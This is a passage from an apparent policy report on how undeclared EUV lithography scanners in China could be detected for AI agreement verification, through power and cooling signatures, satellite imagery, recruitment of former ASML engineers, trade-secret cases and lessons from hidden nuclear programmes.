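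The floor must be extremely still, or the layers of the chip will not line up. Engineers put the floor on a thick concrete slab that rests on its own closely spaced columns and does not touch the walls. A common vibration limit for such floors is 3 to 6 micrometres a second, while people begin to notice vibration at around 100. Builders also avoid sites near railways if they can. In Taiwan, a high-speed line through the Tainan science park worried chipmakers so much that the authorities paid to have the vibration damped.

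Service engineers lift heavy modules out of the scanner with overhead cranes, so the room needs a high ceiling. The Shenzhen prototype, which fills nearly a whole factory floor, would also need an unusually wide room.

An EUV scanner with a tin source also needs a steady flow of hydrogen to keep its mirrors clean, and equipment to burn or dilute the gas afterwards. If a production machine uses 500 litres a minute, it needs about 65 kilograms a day. A lorry trailer of steel cylinders carries perhaps 300 kilograms, so one scanner would need a delivery every four or five days and ten would need about two a day. The owner of a single machine could avoid deliveries by splitting water on site, which would take only about 150 kilowatts of electricity.

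| Requirement | What a satellite can show | What someone nearby can find | What only an insider can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom | Air-handling units, if they stand outdoors | Little | The room |
| Isolated floor | The slab, during construction | The same, for longer | The finished slab |
| Headroom and crane | Building height, from its shadow | Building height | The crane |
| Cooling | Chillers and cooling towers | Fan noise, water use | What they cool |
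| Hydrogen and exhaust | Tanks, trailers, roof stacks | Deliveries | Which machines use it |
| Drive laser | Nothing | Nothing | The laser |
| Quiet ground | Distance to railways and main roads | Vibration readings | Vibration at the machine |
| Electricity | Substation and overhead lines at large sites | Connection size, from grid records | The scanner's share |

The second row matters because the slab and basement are visible from above for only a few months. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) similarly concludes that satellites would be much more likely to detect seabed data centres during construction or maintenance than in normal operation. Satellite companies keep old images, so an analyst who becomes suspicious of a building in 2027 can look up how its foundations were laid in 2022. This method does not work for a scanner installed in an existing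 cleanroom.

### A power budget for EUV

ASML's *Reporting on sustainable long‑term value creation* gives the NXE:3800E's energy use as 5.5 kilowatt-hours per wafer pass, measured in 2025. At 220 wafers an hour, that is 1.2 megawatts. *Shining brighter* (van Gerven, 2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy TechInsights that one EUV scanner uses up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours a year, or an average of 1.2 megawatts. TechInsights may have started from ASML's data, so the two figures may not be independent.

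Much of this electricity probably goes to the drive laser. Assuming the laser turns 3% of its electricity into light, it needs almost 700 kilowatts to produce 20 kilowatts of light. A Chinese source that was half as efficient at turning laser light into EUV would need twice the laser power to run at the same speed, and the whole machine would draw nearly two megawatts. A weak research source would draw far less. Langdao Silex's 1,000-watt laser probably needs only tens of kilowatts, about as much as a small office building.

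The next table adds the electricity used around the scanner. The allowances for chillers and the cleanroom are rough guesses, and the published scanner figures may already include some of the cooling. The last row uses TechInsights' estimate, also from van Gerven, that EUV uses about 10% of a fab's electricity.

| | One EUV scanner | Ten EUV scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners alone | 1.2 MW | 12 MW |
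| With chillers, at a quarter extra | 1.5 MW | 15 MW |
| With a cleanroom and test equipment, at 0.5 MW per scanner | 2 MW | 20 MW |
| Whole fab, if EUV takes 10% of the electricity | 12 MW | 120 MW |

An eleventh scanner hidden in the 120-megawatt fab would add 1% to its electricity consumption. Hot weather can change consumption by more than that, because the chillers use more power. The net increase might be smaller than 1%, since an EUV exposure replaces several immersion exposures and the etching and coating between them. Ten hidden machines would add 10%. Someone with the meter readings and a good knowledge of the process might question that, but a fab that had raised its output would look the same. An immersion scanner uses roughly a tenth as much electricity as an EUV one, so an outsider could not detect one in a working fab from the fab's electricity use.

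Monitoring electricity use is much more useful for a fab that is supposed to be closed. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists satellite images and electricity monitoring as ways to verify a shutdown. If the operator has also switched off the cleanroom's air system, a steady load of two megawatts would need explaining.

### One scanner in a building of its own

The closest published research on finding a two-megawatt building concerns data centres, which also turn nearly all their electricity into heat. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well each detection method works as facilities get smaller. It puts the limit for satellite images at about 10 megawatts, based on a classifier Joshua Clymer built in 2025. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below, which had capacities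 of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. One of those four drew as much power as a single EUV scanner.

Larger sites are easier to spot because of their cooling equipment. Cooling towers are economic only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and an array of them beside a small building looks odd. A one-megawatt site uses air-cooled chillers, long boxes on the roof or beside the building that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets also use. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit rests on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The agencies may also do worse at finding scanners, because they have few known sites to learn from. TechInsights tracks only 31 fabs that use EUV, with another 28 to come by the end of 2030, according to eeNews Europe's *Power is next challenge for EUV lithography*.

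Overhead power lines would not help either. Even public satellite images show the transmission lines to aluminium smelters and desalination plants, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes on verification. But a lone scanner and its cleanroom need only two megawatts, which the ordinary city network can supply, often through a buried cable. *Nonproliferation and fusion power plants* (2022) covers a comparable nuclear case, the smallest fusion device that could secretly make bomb material. It concludes that the device's supply lines, power conversion buildings and cooling would give it away, but the device would draw 40 megawatts, twenty times as much as the scanner and cleanroom.

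Grid records could show a two-megawatt customer that is not visible in images, and a production scanner running day and night would have an unusually flat load. Data centres, telephone exchanges, cold stores and many chemical plants have flat loads too. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres alone of a megawatt or more worldwide. A prototype under test would not have a flat load, because engineers keep stopping it. The records also belong to the suspected state. The draft treaty argues that electricity data is less sensitive than other intelligence and so easier to share, while *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) allows for obtaining it by espionage.

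A hidden production line should be easier to detect. By TechInsights' ratio, even a small line built around one EUV scanner would draw about 12 megawatts, just above Clymer's limit. A small line is probably less efficient than a large one, so it could draw more. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that secret fabs cannot make frontier AI chips today because they would have to be too large and complex. Their judgement does not apply to a secret scanner in a declared fab.

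### Heat

Thermal cameras on satellites measure how warm a surface is. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes infrared imaging as particularly promising for finding concealed data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests looking for buildings that stay at nearly the same temperature all day.

A scanner is hard to detect with thermal imaging. If all 1.2 megawatts of its heat left through a patch of ground 100 metres square, about the size of one pixel in the best-known free thermal images, it would add 120 watts per square metre, while the midday sun adds up to 1,000. The contrast would be better at night, but chillers release most of the heat as warm air, which a thermal camera hardly registers. Sharper images could show the warm chillers, but not what they cool. A steady temperature doesn't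 help identify a chip plant, because every cleanroom keeps one, including those used to make medicines.

### Light sources that need their own building

These estimates all assume a laser-driven tin source, which fits inside an ordinary fab. A free-electron laser takes up much more room because it needs a linear accelerator. The accelerator sends a beam of electrons through a row of magnets with alternating poles, where the electrons bunch together and emit light in step. Designs save electricity by sending the used beam back through the accelerator, which recovers most of its energy.

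KEK, Japan's accelerator research organisation, has designed such a machine for lithography. It would be 200 metres long and 20 metres wide and would supply several scanners with more than a kilowatt of EUV light each, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Manufacturing Bits*. *The Development of Energy-Recovery Linacs* (2022) gives its beam energy as 800 million electronvolts and reports that energy recovery cuts the power discarded with the beam from 8 megawatts to 100 kilowatts. A long, narrow, heavily shielded hall next to a fab would be easy to spot from above, especially during construction.

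An accelerator could use less electricity per scanner than a laser-driven source. The start-up xLight plans an accelerator in a separate hall that would feed up to 20 scanners. It estimates that the source would use 400 kilowatts per scanner with all 20 connected, or 8 megawatts in total (Nguyen 2024, *High-average-power ERL FEL for EUV Lithography*), but it has not yet built the machine. KEK's team also expects its accelerator to use less electricity per scanner than a laser-driven tin source (Nakamura 2023, *High-power EUV free-electron laser for future lithography*).

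The building's shape could become less distinctive. *Cavity-based compact light source for extreme ultraviolet lithography* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a source of about 2 kilowatts that needs electrons of only 330 million electronvolts, because it uses light at a multiple of the frequency the electrons would normally emit. If length shrank in proportion to energy, KEK's 200 metres would become about 80, which an ordinary factory could hide, though the curves that turn the beam round might not shrink as much.

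Storage rings raise the same problem. A German study, *Extreme Ultraviolet (EUV) Sources for Lithography based on Synchrotron Radiation*, calculated that a conventional small ring would emit less than 50 watts of EUV from its whole circumference, which is too little for production. The stronger ring proposed at Tsinghua University would be only 32 to 48 metres across, and its builders could put it under a round or square roof. South China Morning Post's *China plans to build a giant chip factory driven by particle accelerator* describes a larger project, a factory with several lithography machines around one accelerator. If China built that, the size of the site and the pipes or tunnels between the buildings would probably be more useful for identifying it than the roof.

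### A false alarm in Beijing

In September 2023 a picture of a construction site spread online with the claim that Tsinghua University had achieved home-grown EUV production by building a giant version of ASML's machine in Xiong'an, a new city near Beijing. Fan (2023), in *China Electronics Engineering Design Institute Denies Country Is Building EUV Lithography Machine*, reports that the institute, which helped design the site, denied the claim. The picture showed the High Energy Photon Source, a synchrotron for X-ray research in Beijing's Huairou district that had been under construction since 2019.

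Anyone could have checked the denial. The site covers 976 mu (65 hectares), according to Huairou Science City's *High Energy Photon Source (HEPS)* (2024), and its buildings look like a magnifying glass from above, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *High Energy Photon Source* (2025). The rumour continued anyway, and in May 2025 Hutcheson was still answering a claim that Beijing was developing an EUV "mega source" there with 1,000 times the power of an ASML machine. The synchrotron passed its performance tests later that year.

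The building was a synchrotron, as its shape suggested, but its purpose was misidentified. Synchrotrons have uses in EUV research, so an analyst should not rule them out altogether.

### The Guanlan factories

The best-known use of imagery on Chinese chip sites is a May 2025 Financial Times investigation of three factories in Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen. Asia Business Daily's *Building an 'AI Supply Chain' in Shenzhen with Equipment, Design, and Production* reports that the newspaper compared pictures from 2022 and April 2025. They showed that a large complex begun in 2022 had gone up quickly. OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei’s advanced chip production line in China* adds that the three factories shared a distinctive style. This suggested a common client or designer.

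The rest came from people familiar with the sites and from reporters who visited the area. They said Huawei ran one factory, the toolmaker SiCarrier another and the memory maker SwaySure the third, with Huawei behind all three. Heise's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* reports that Huawei's plant was making seven-nanometre chips for phones and AI, but questions whether a newcomer could manage this alone and suggests SMIC may be helping. The pictures could not confirm any of this or show which lithography machines were inside.

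They did not even show who occupied the buildings. Sources told DigiTimes that the plant attributed to Huawei was probably SwaySure's. The same article cites a satellite analysis by The Elec, a Korean trade publication, which suggests that SwaySure runs three fabs. Company records do not settle the question either. Sinocities' *China's chip cities* points out that the registry lists a Shenzhen city investment group as SiCarrier's sole owner, while the US Commerce Department lists "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" among SiCarrier's aliases.

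The DigiTimes article also reports that one of SwaySure's fabs uses only Chinese tools from SiCarrier, which matters more for this search than the ownership. A fab cannot make chips without lithography, so either a Chinese scanner is working there or "only" is an exaggeration. According to TrendForce, the 30 or so tools that SiCarrier showed at a trade fair in March 2025 included etching, testing and deposition equipment. TrendForce mentions no scanner. An analyst should put this fab near the top of the list because of the report about its tools, since nothing in the imagery sets it apart from its neighbours.

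### Laser laboratories and other lookalikes

Images are far more informative when the machine determines the building's shape. In January 2025, The Japan Times (2025) carried a Reuters report on a site in Mianyang, in south-western China. Decker Eveleth, a researcher at the American research organisation CNA, saw four outlying arms for lasers around a central hall, a layout much like that of the National Ignition Facility in California, and concluded that the site was a laser fusion centre. According to CNN, contract documents he obtained described the project the same way. Asia Times' *Behind China's secret laser facility* (2025) objected to the impression that the site was a newly discovered secret, though a project known to specialists can still be news to everyone else.

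A laser-driven EUV scanner does not need a building with a distinctive shape, so the usual problem is that innocent buildings look suitable for one. Laser laboratories have clean, stable floors and large power supplies. Display factories look even more suitable, because they have enormous cleanrooms, use hydrogen and run their own lithography machines, which print circuits on glass. Satellite assembly halls have cleanrooms with high ceilings and cranes. Any of these buildings could also be used to hide a real scanner.

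The simplest place to hide a scanner is a declared fab. Baker distinguishes between AI chips hidden among declared ones, in areas that supposedly hold none, and in secret rooms. A scanner could be hidden in any of these ways without changing the outside of the building. Hiding one underground is harder. Scher and Thiergart note that intelligence agencies already have methods for detecting underground construction, though these may not show what the space is for. A scanner hall is also small compared with a mine or a metro station, so builders could pass it off as part of either.

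### From a list to a shortlist

The IAEA regularly uses satellite images to check what states tell it and to plan inspections, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends using images to find hidden data centres mainly in combination with inspections of suspect sites. An analyst looking for scanners first has to narrow the list of candidate buildings. Suppose the list has 2,000 innocent industrial buildings and one that houses a working EUV prototype. The table applies five checks in turn. All the percentages are invented, and the calculation treats the checks as independent.

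| Check | Innocent buildings that pass | Innocent buildings left | Chance that the real site passes | Chance that it is still on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built or refitted since 2019 | 50% | 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| Power and cooling for 1 to 10 MW | 30% | 300 | 90% | 81% |
| Hydrogen on site | 10% | 30 | 70% | 57% |
| Well away from railways | 70% | 21 | 90% | 51% |
| Occupier tied to lithography | 5% | 1 | 80% | 41% |

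The four physical checks leave 21 innocent buildings on the list, and there is about an even chance that they have already ruled out the real site. The last check shortens the list the most, and it relies on company records and informants, as the Guanlan case did. It starts from a manageable 22 candidates. DigiTimes counts nine fabs run by three firms in Huawei's network and ten Huawei research sites, and SwaySure has another three fabs.

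Scoring the buildings would be safer than ruling them out, because a single wrong check could rule out the real site for good. With the invented figures, hydrogen on site multiplies the odds that a building is the site by seven, and no visible hydrogen cuts them to a third. Distance from railways multiplies the odds by only 1.3, while an occupier tied to lithography multiplies them by 16. A building with the right occupier and no sign of hydrogen would stay on the list, with odds about five times higher than at the start.

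## Following recruits and gathering secret intelligence

Checking whether the occupier had ties to lithography shortened the list of suspect sites the most, but pictures of a building rarely identify the people who work in it. Few engineers have helped build an advanced scanner, and those who have know things that no drawing contains, such as how to keep tin off a collector for months. *Beyond Borders* (Girardi and Horan, 2026), a study of Chinese interference written for the Dutch government, points out that export controls and investment screening do not capture knowledge that leaves with an employee. A state that wants its own scanner has good reason to hire these engineers, and outsiders can sometimes notice when they leave.

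### Recruitment for the Shenzhen project

In 2019 China launched a drive to hire chip experts working abroad. It offered signing bonuses starting at 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and subsidies for buying a home, according to policy documents that Reuters reviewed. Two people familiar with the recruitment said that some naturalised citizens of other countries received Chinese passports and kept their foreign ones, although China officially prohibits dual citizenship.

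Two Chinese employees of ASML in the Netherlands told Reuters that Huawei recruiters had approached them since at least 2020. Huawei did not respond to the agency's questions. Companies commonly approach rivals' staff, so these approaches alone are weak evidence of a secret scanner.

The team that built the Shenzhen prototype includes recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers and scientists. Reuters' sources said such people still have sensitive knowledge but face fewer professional constraints. Retirement also helps hide their recruitment, because people don't usually expect a retired engineer to have a new employer.

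One veteran engineer received an identity card in a false name along with his signing bonus. Inside the compound he recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases, and he was told to call them by those names at work. A second person independently confirmed the false cards, which hid the recruits' identities from other workers. An investigator who obtained a staff list would therefore find few names that matched ASML's records, and would need photographs or travel records to connect the two.

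The sources also said that reverse-engineering the machines would have been nearly impossible without the ASML veterans. If that is right, a programme almost has to recruit such veterans, at least until it has trained its own engineers to replace them.

### Thefts and prosecutions

ASML's best-known trade-secret case also began with departing staff. Zongchang Yu, an engineer who left ASML in 2012, founded two companies a month apart in 2014: XTAL in California and Dongfang Jingyuan in Beijing. An article on the website of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes what followed. XTAL hired engineers from the ASML division that makes software that corrects mask patterns so that they print accurately. The engineers told their managers they would be working on something else. When one of them resigned in August 2015, ASML examined his computer and found that he had been working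 for both companies and had copied files. Another had taken all two million lines of the software's source code.

A jury found against XTAL in November 2018. ASML (2019) announced a final judgment of $845 million, mostly for the research costs that XTAL had saved. The judgment was against the company, not against an engineer as Reuters describes it. XTAL was bankrupt, and ASML expected to collect nothing. Two of the engineers later pleaded guilty to taking computer data. Yu had left for China before the police came to arrest him, and went on to run Dongfang in Beijing with government support.

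It is less clear whether Beijing directed the theft. ASML's lawyers told the court it was "a plot to get technology for the Chinese government". After the verdict, Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, said a handful of employees had broken the law to enrich themselves. Neither statement settles the question, because the lawyers were trying to win a trial and Wennink was running a company whose third-biggest market was China.

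XTAL was fairly easy to catch because it sold its software to ASML's own customers, and in January 2016 it won a $27 million contract with Samsung. A secret scanner programme would sell nothing abroad, so a company it stole from would have to notice the theft some other way. According to press reports from October 2023 that Girardi and Horan cite, another former ASML employee took company secrets to Huawei.

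Courts have handled several similar cases since. IO+'s *Industrial espionage* (2026) reports that in July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a former employee of ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for sharing technical information with a contact in Russia. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced a former TSMC engineer, Chen Li-ming, to ten years for passing secrets about two-nanometre chips to the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. In August 2026 a jury in Chicago convicted a former Philips engineer who had copied designs for medical X-ray tubes in 2017 and passed them to a Chinese competitor, which still sells the tubes.

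Applications to government "talent plans" could be valuable in a search for scanners, since applicants have to explain what they can offer and to whom. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing AI secrets, including chip designs. According to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026), the evidence included his application to a talent plan in Shanghai, in which he wrote that he would help China build computing infrastructure to an international standard.

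None of these prosecutions concerned a Chinese scanner. Reuters could not determine whether anyone had taken legal action against the former ASML employees in the Shenzhen project.

Dutch intelligence warnings are even more general. In 2024 the military service, MIVD, listed company insiders among China's ways of getting technology, alongside cyber espionage, acquisitions, evasion of export restrictions and reverse engineering (*Chinese spies target Dutch industries to strengthen military, intelligence agency says*, from Reuters). The general service, AIVD, said in April 2026 that the Chinese threat to Dutch economic security had deepened during 2025. China denies acting illegally (*Dutch facing biggest security threat in decades, intelligence agency says*, from Reuters). *AIVD blijft waarschuwen voor diefstal van kennis* (2026), from Punt., the news site of a Dutch university of applied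 sciences, reports that the AIVD said it had foiled several attempts to acquire knowledge in the previous year but gave no details.

These warnings make recruitment by China more believable, but they provide little evidence about whether an undeclared scanner exists, because a country trying to catch up in chips, aircraft and ships would collect foreign technology either way.

### Departures, advertisements and scientists who go quiet

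Departures are a better warning sign when counted by speciality than when tracked person by person. If 50 EUV optics specialists left their employers each year and five of them usually had no visible next job, chance alone would be a very poor explanation for a year in which 15 had none. A simultaneous rise among specialists in light sources, optics and wafer stages would be stronger evidence, because few employers besides a scanner maker need all three. Retired staff should be counted separately, since most of them have no next job.

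Companies have the best data for following recruits. Girardi and Horan observe that firms usually detect suspicious activity before the state does, and want a secure channel for firms and the state to share information. ASML could report staff departures by speciality without naming anyone.

Job advertisements are easier to collect. In March 2025 the Changchun Institute, which worked on the prototype's optics, advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates, research grants of up to 4 million yuan and personal subsidies of 1 million yuan. The advertisement suggests that the institute had plenty of money but was short of such researchers, and it does not indicate how well the optics worked. Advertisements for engineers to install and maintain Chinese scanners in customers' fabs would be better evidence of finished machines. Employers take advertisements down once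 they fill the posts, so someone has to save copies as they appear. A project that recruits privately and hands out false identity cards may not advertise.

Scientists who stop publishing can also reveal a secret programme. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals no longer carried papers on nuclear fission, although the field had been active two years earlier. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet bomb programme.

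The same method could work for lithography if the observer knew how much each scientist normally published. If papers came at random, a scientist who averaged four a year would have a blank year only about 2% of the time, but one who averaged one a year would have a blank year 37% of the time. Scientists also stop publishing because they fall ill, become managers or join companies, and most engineers in industry never published much. If a whole group at one institute stopped publishing in the same year, that would be much stronger evidence than one person stopping. But papers appear months after the work, so the gap would show only a year or two after the group joined the project.

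Some recruits do not go quiet. Lin Nan's light source team in Shanghai, for example, files patents under its own name.

### Privacy law and the danger of suspecting people for their origin

European privacy law limits how far a company can track its former employees. An employer needs a specific purpose and a legal ground to collect personal data, and it cannot keep the data indefinitely. Former ASML staff remain bound by confidentiality clauses, but the company has found these hard to enforce across borders. National security services work under separate laws that give them more freedom.

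Since 2022 the Dutch government has been working on a bill to screen master's students and researchers before they can work in sensitive fields. The education minister, Rianne Letschert, told parliament in April 2026 that she would not introduce it that year. Universities object that screening would be expensive, stifle international cooperation and mostly provide false security, according to Punt. Since 15 May 2025 it has also been a crime in the Netherlands to leak sensitive information that is not a state secret, or to act for a foreign government, where this could seriously harm Dutch interests, according to the AIVD's annual report (2026).

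Girardi and Horan want companies to identify their most valuable secrets and screen staff according to their access to those secrets. The standard Dutch certificate of conduct does not help much, because it ignores what applicants did outside the Netherlands and the EU. But they note that screening people solely because of their ethnicity would be illegal discrimination under Dutch labour law.

Suspecting people because of their Chinese origin would also be a poor way to find recruits. Suppose that a company employs 3,000 people born in China and that a secret project hires 30 of them. Anyone who suspected all 3,000 would be wrong 99 times out of 100. Origin is no more useful among engineers who move to China, since most of them were probably born there, whether they move to join a secret laboratory, work at a university or look after their parents. A search based on Chinese origin would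 also have missed the former ASML employee who passed information to Russia.

The US Justice Department's "China Initiative" against economic espionage, which ran from 2018 to 2022, is a warning. Critics complained that it had begun prosecuting academics of Chinese descent over paperwork. Prosecutors dropped the case against Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2022, and the department ended the programme a month later. Such cases also deprive investigators of potential sources, because the people most likely to hear about a recruitment offer are the recipient's colleagues and friends.

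The AIVD believes that China deliberately sends some Chinese students and researchers to the West, but that they do not necessarily come as spies and may later face pressure to share what they have learned. Anyone facing such pressure needs a safe way to report it. The AIVD already talks to employers whose staff interest the Moroccan intelligence services, partly in the hope that more people will come forward.

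### Agents, intercepts and computer access

Intelligence services can learn things that purchases and satellite pictures don't show. A human source inside the project can explain what a machine is for, what goes wrong with it and when its builders expect it to work. The public knows how far the Shenzhen prototype had progressed only because people with knowledge of the project talked to Reuters.

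Intercepted calls and messages are better for mapping a network. Encryption may hide the contents, but records of who contacted whom can connect an optics institute to a trading company and a building in Shenzhen. Hacking into computers can provide the most detail. An intruder who copied a scanner's test logs would have its source power, alignment errors and running time, and could tell how far along its development was without an informant.

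China's own operations suggest how much such access can yield. Girardi and Horan recount how Chimaera, a Chinese hacking group, stole chip designs from NXP between 2017 and 2020. Blik op Nieuws' *Veiligheidsdiensten AIVD en MIVD verwachten meer Chinese cyberaanvallen*, published in October 2026, describes a typical route in which hackers break in through internet-facing devices such as firewalls, sometimes with access to the devices' secret source code. Western services presumably use similar methods against Chinese targets, but it is not publicly known how well these work.

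The people running China's lithography effort have taken precautions against all three. Reuters' sources said that Huawei isolates its chip teams from one another and that few employees know the full scope of the work. Staff on these teams often sleep on site and cannot go home during the working week, and those on more sensitive tasks have restricted access to phones.

Isolation makes a leak less likely by limiting how many people understand the project. As an invented example, suppose each of those people independently has a one in 200 chance each year of telling an outsider. If 500 people understand the project, the chance that at least one talks within a year is 92%. If only 50 do, it is 22%, rising to 53% over three years. An intelligence service may still not learn of a leak, for example if someone tells only a friend.

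A phone ban can itself draw attention to a site. If dozens of phones drop off the network near the same building every Monday and return on Friday, someone with access to location data might notice. A ban inside the compound also does not cover its suppliers, who have to exchange orders, drawings and complaints with somebody. Girardi and Horan make a similar point about the Netherlands, where subcontractors and university partners are more exposed than the best-protected engineering sites.

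Each worker who reverse-engineers scanner parts has a camera filming their desk. The recordings presumably make it harder to smuggle anything out, but a video archive of every part would be very valuable to an intruder. Keeping the archive off the internet would help but would not fully protect it. The Stuxnet virus damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection, probably because someone carried the virus in on a USB stick.

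Recruiting agents in China is particularly hard. The New York Times reported in 2017 that China had killed or imprisoned 18 to 20 of the CIA's sources between 2010 and 2012. Sources can also lie. An Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball falsely told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and American officials used his account to argue for the 2003 invasion.

An insider may also go public without any contact with a foreign intelligence service. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's Dimona nuclear site, gave a British newspaper photographs from inside it, and Israel jailed him for 18 years. An agreement on scanners could offer such people a confidential way to report and a new home abroad, but it could do little for relatives who stayed behind.

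### Why secret evidence is hard to use in public

A government that publishes secret evidence may reveal how it got that evidence. If a photograph could have come from only five people, publishing it puts all five in danger. This may be why American officials would not show the evidence they claimed to have in the ASML dispute of June 2026. The evidence may also have been weak, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

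Exposure also endangers the services' own staff. Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van der Lee* (2026), a set of Dutch parliamentary questions, concerns a newspaper report that the Chinese government had published the names of AIVD and MIVD employees. The report appeared in December 2025, during a dispute over the Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia.

Sharing evidence privately with an inspection body is a partial solution. In February 1993 the United States let the IAEA show its governing board American satellite images of suspected nuclear waste sites in North Korea, and the board then backed the agency's demand to visit them. The images were easier to share than an agent's report would have been, because everyone already knew that the United States had satellites. North Korea refused the visit and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

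An intelligence service can also use a secret to find public evidence. If an agent revealed which building housed a scanner, the service could point analysts to old satellite images, company records or a traceable shipment, and publish only those. This takes time and works only if such evidence exists.

Even a well-founded suspicion can be wrong. In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. After long negotiations, an American team inspected the site in 1999 and found empty tunnels.

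### How long hidden nuclear programmes lasted

Hidden nuclear programmes are the best available test of these methods. The table shows the time from the approximate start of each programme or plant to the year when a government, inspectors or another outside group publicly identified it. Some intelligence services knew earlier.

| Programme or plant | Start | Public detection | Years | What gave it away |
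|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's electromagnetic separation | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | A defector, then inspections after a lost war |
| Khan's sales network | About 1987 | 2003 | 16 | Agents inside it and a seized cargo |
| Iran's centrifuge programme | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | The exposure of Natanz |
| Natanz enrichment plant | About 2000 | 2002 | 2 | An exiled opposition group |
| Fordow enrichment plant | About 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Western intelligence |
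| Syria's reactor | About 2001 | 2007 to 2008 | 6 to 7 | Photographs from inside |
| North Korea's enrichment | Late 1990s | 2002 (suspected), 2010 (seen) | About 5, then about 13 | Intelligence on purchases, then an invitation |

Iraq turned to secret uranium enrichment after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer has argued that the bombing prompted the change. Its scientists worked on electromagnetic separation, which bends a beam of uranium ions in a magnetic field so that the lighter isotope lands in its own collector. The method dated from the Manhattan Project, and most Western analysts thought it too old and inefficient for anyone to revive. Inspectors regularly visited the declared reactors at Tuwaitha while Iraqi scientists developed separators elsewhere on the same site. In 1991 American aircraft bombed the main separation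 plant, at Tarmiya, apparently without knowing what it was for. People searching for undeclared scanners could similarly overlook one if they looked only for copies of ASML's machines.

The Khan network began with a departing employee. The Economist recounts that in the 1970s the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan stole blueprints from a Dutch laboratory, which Pakistan used to start its weapons programme and which helped start others in North Korea, Iran and Libya. He had gone home by the end of 1975. A Dutch court convicted him in his absence in 1983, but an appeal court overturned the verdict on procedural grounds. By about 1987 his network was selling centrifuge technology to Iran. American and British intelligence eventually infiltrated the network, reportedly with help from a Swiss engineer, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya stopped. The 16 years in the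 table are partly the result of their decision to let the network run for years so they could learn more about it.

Iran's case shows that finding a plant early doesn't mean finding the programme early. An exile group exposed Natanz about two years after construction began, before the plant was working. Iran admitted to the IAEA only afterwards that its centrifuge research went back to 1985. Fordow, built inside a mountain near Qom, also became public before it enriched any uranium. American officials said they had been following it for years.

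Satellites photographed Syria's reactor building during construction, but the builders had hidden its telltale shape with ordinary-looking walls and a roof. Israel obtained photographs from inside in early 2007 and bombed the building that September. The American government released some of the photographs in April 2008, and the IAEA concluded in 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor.

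The North Korean case is the least reassuring. In 2002 American officials accused the country of secretly enriching uranium, mainly because of its purchases and its links to Khan. By 2007 they had only moderate confidence that the programme still existed. In November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, a modern hall of about 2,000 centrifuges at Yongbyon, its best-known nuclear site. Governments had watched Yongbyon for decades but had not announced the hall's existence.

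Human sources exposed more of these programmes than satellites did. Satellite images helped once someone knew where to look, and purchases raised suspicion but proved little. The table includes only programmes that came to light, so its durations probably understate how long a hidden programme can last. A state can also end a programme before anyone proves it existed. South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before admitting to them in 1993, though many governments had suspected it.

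### How far the comparison holds

The Shenzhen prototype would fit into the table. China's recruitment drive began in 2019, and the public learned of the machine in December 2025, about six years later and less than a year after it was finished. But no treaty banned the machine, so its builders kept it secret to protect a commercial and strategic advantage, not to hide a violation.

Nuclear inspectors have a great advantage that scanner inspectors would lack, because uranium and plutonium leave radioactive traces that can outlast a clean-up. In 2003 the IAEA found particles of enriched uranium at the Kalaye Electric workshop in Tehran, although Iran had refurbished the building before letting inspectors take samples. A scanner leaves no such trace, because its light stays inside the vacuum chamber and the tin from its light source is a common industrial metal. An inspector who arrived after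 the owners had moved the machine would have to rely on documents, foundations and the chips it had made.

The civilian industry around scanners is also far larger than the one around centrifuges. A country without nuclear power has little reason to own a centrifuge hall, but China has hundreds of lawful immersion scanners and many thousands of people who work with them. It is ordinary there for an engineer to move between fabs or for a building to have a cleanroom. This helps hide a DUV machine much more than an EUV one.

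The size of a lithography project helps inspectors. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that several countries had developed basic centrifuges with small teams and little foreign help, but the Chinese lithography effort reportedly involves thousands of engineers. A project that size has more people who might talk and more suppliers whose computers an intelligence service could hack. This advantage is limited because most of those engineers may believe they are working on lawful DUV machines.

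Insiders may also be less willing to talk than those who exposed nuclear programmes, some of whom feared the weapons or hated the government that wanted them. Few people fear a chipmaking machine, and many Chinese engineers are proud of breaking a foreign monopoly. Insiders might become more willing to talk if an agreement made undeclared scanners illegal and the public understood why, but a government that broke the agreement could also raise the penalties for talking.

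## Reading patents, papers, tenders and company records

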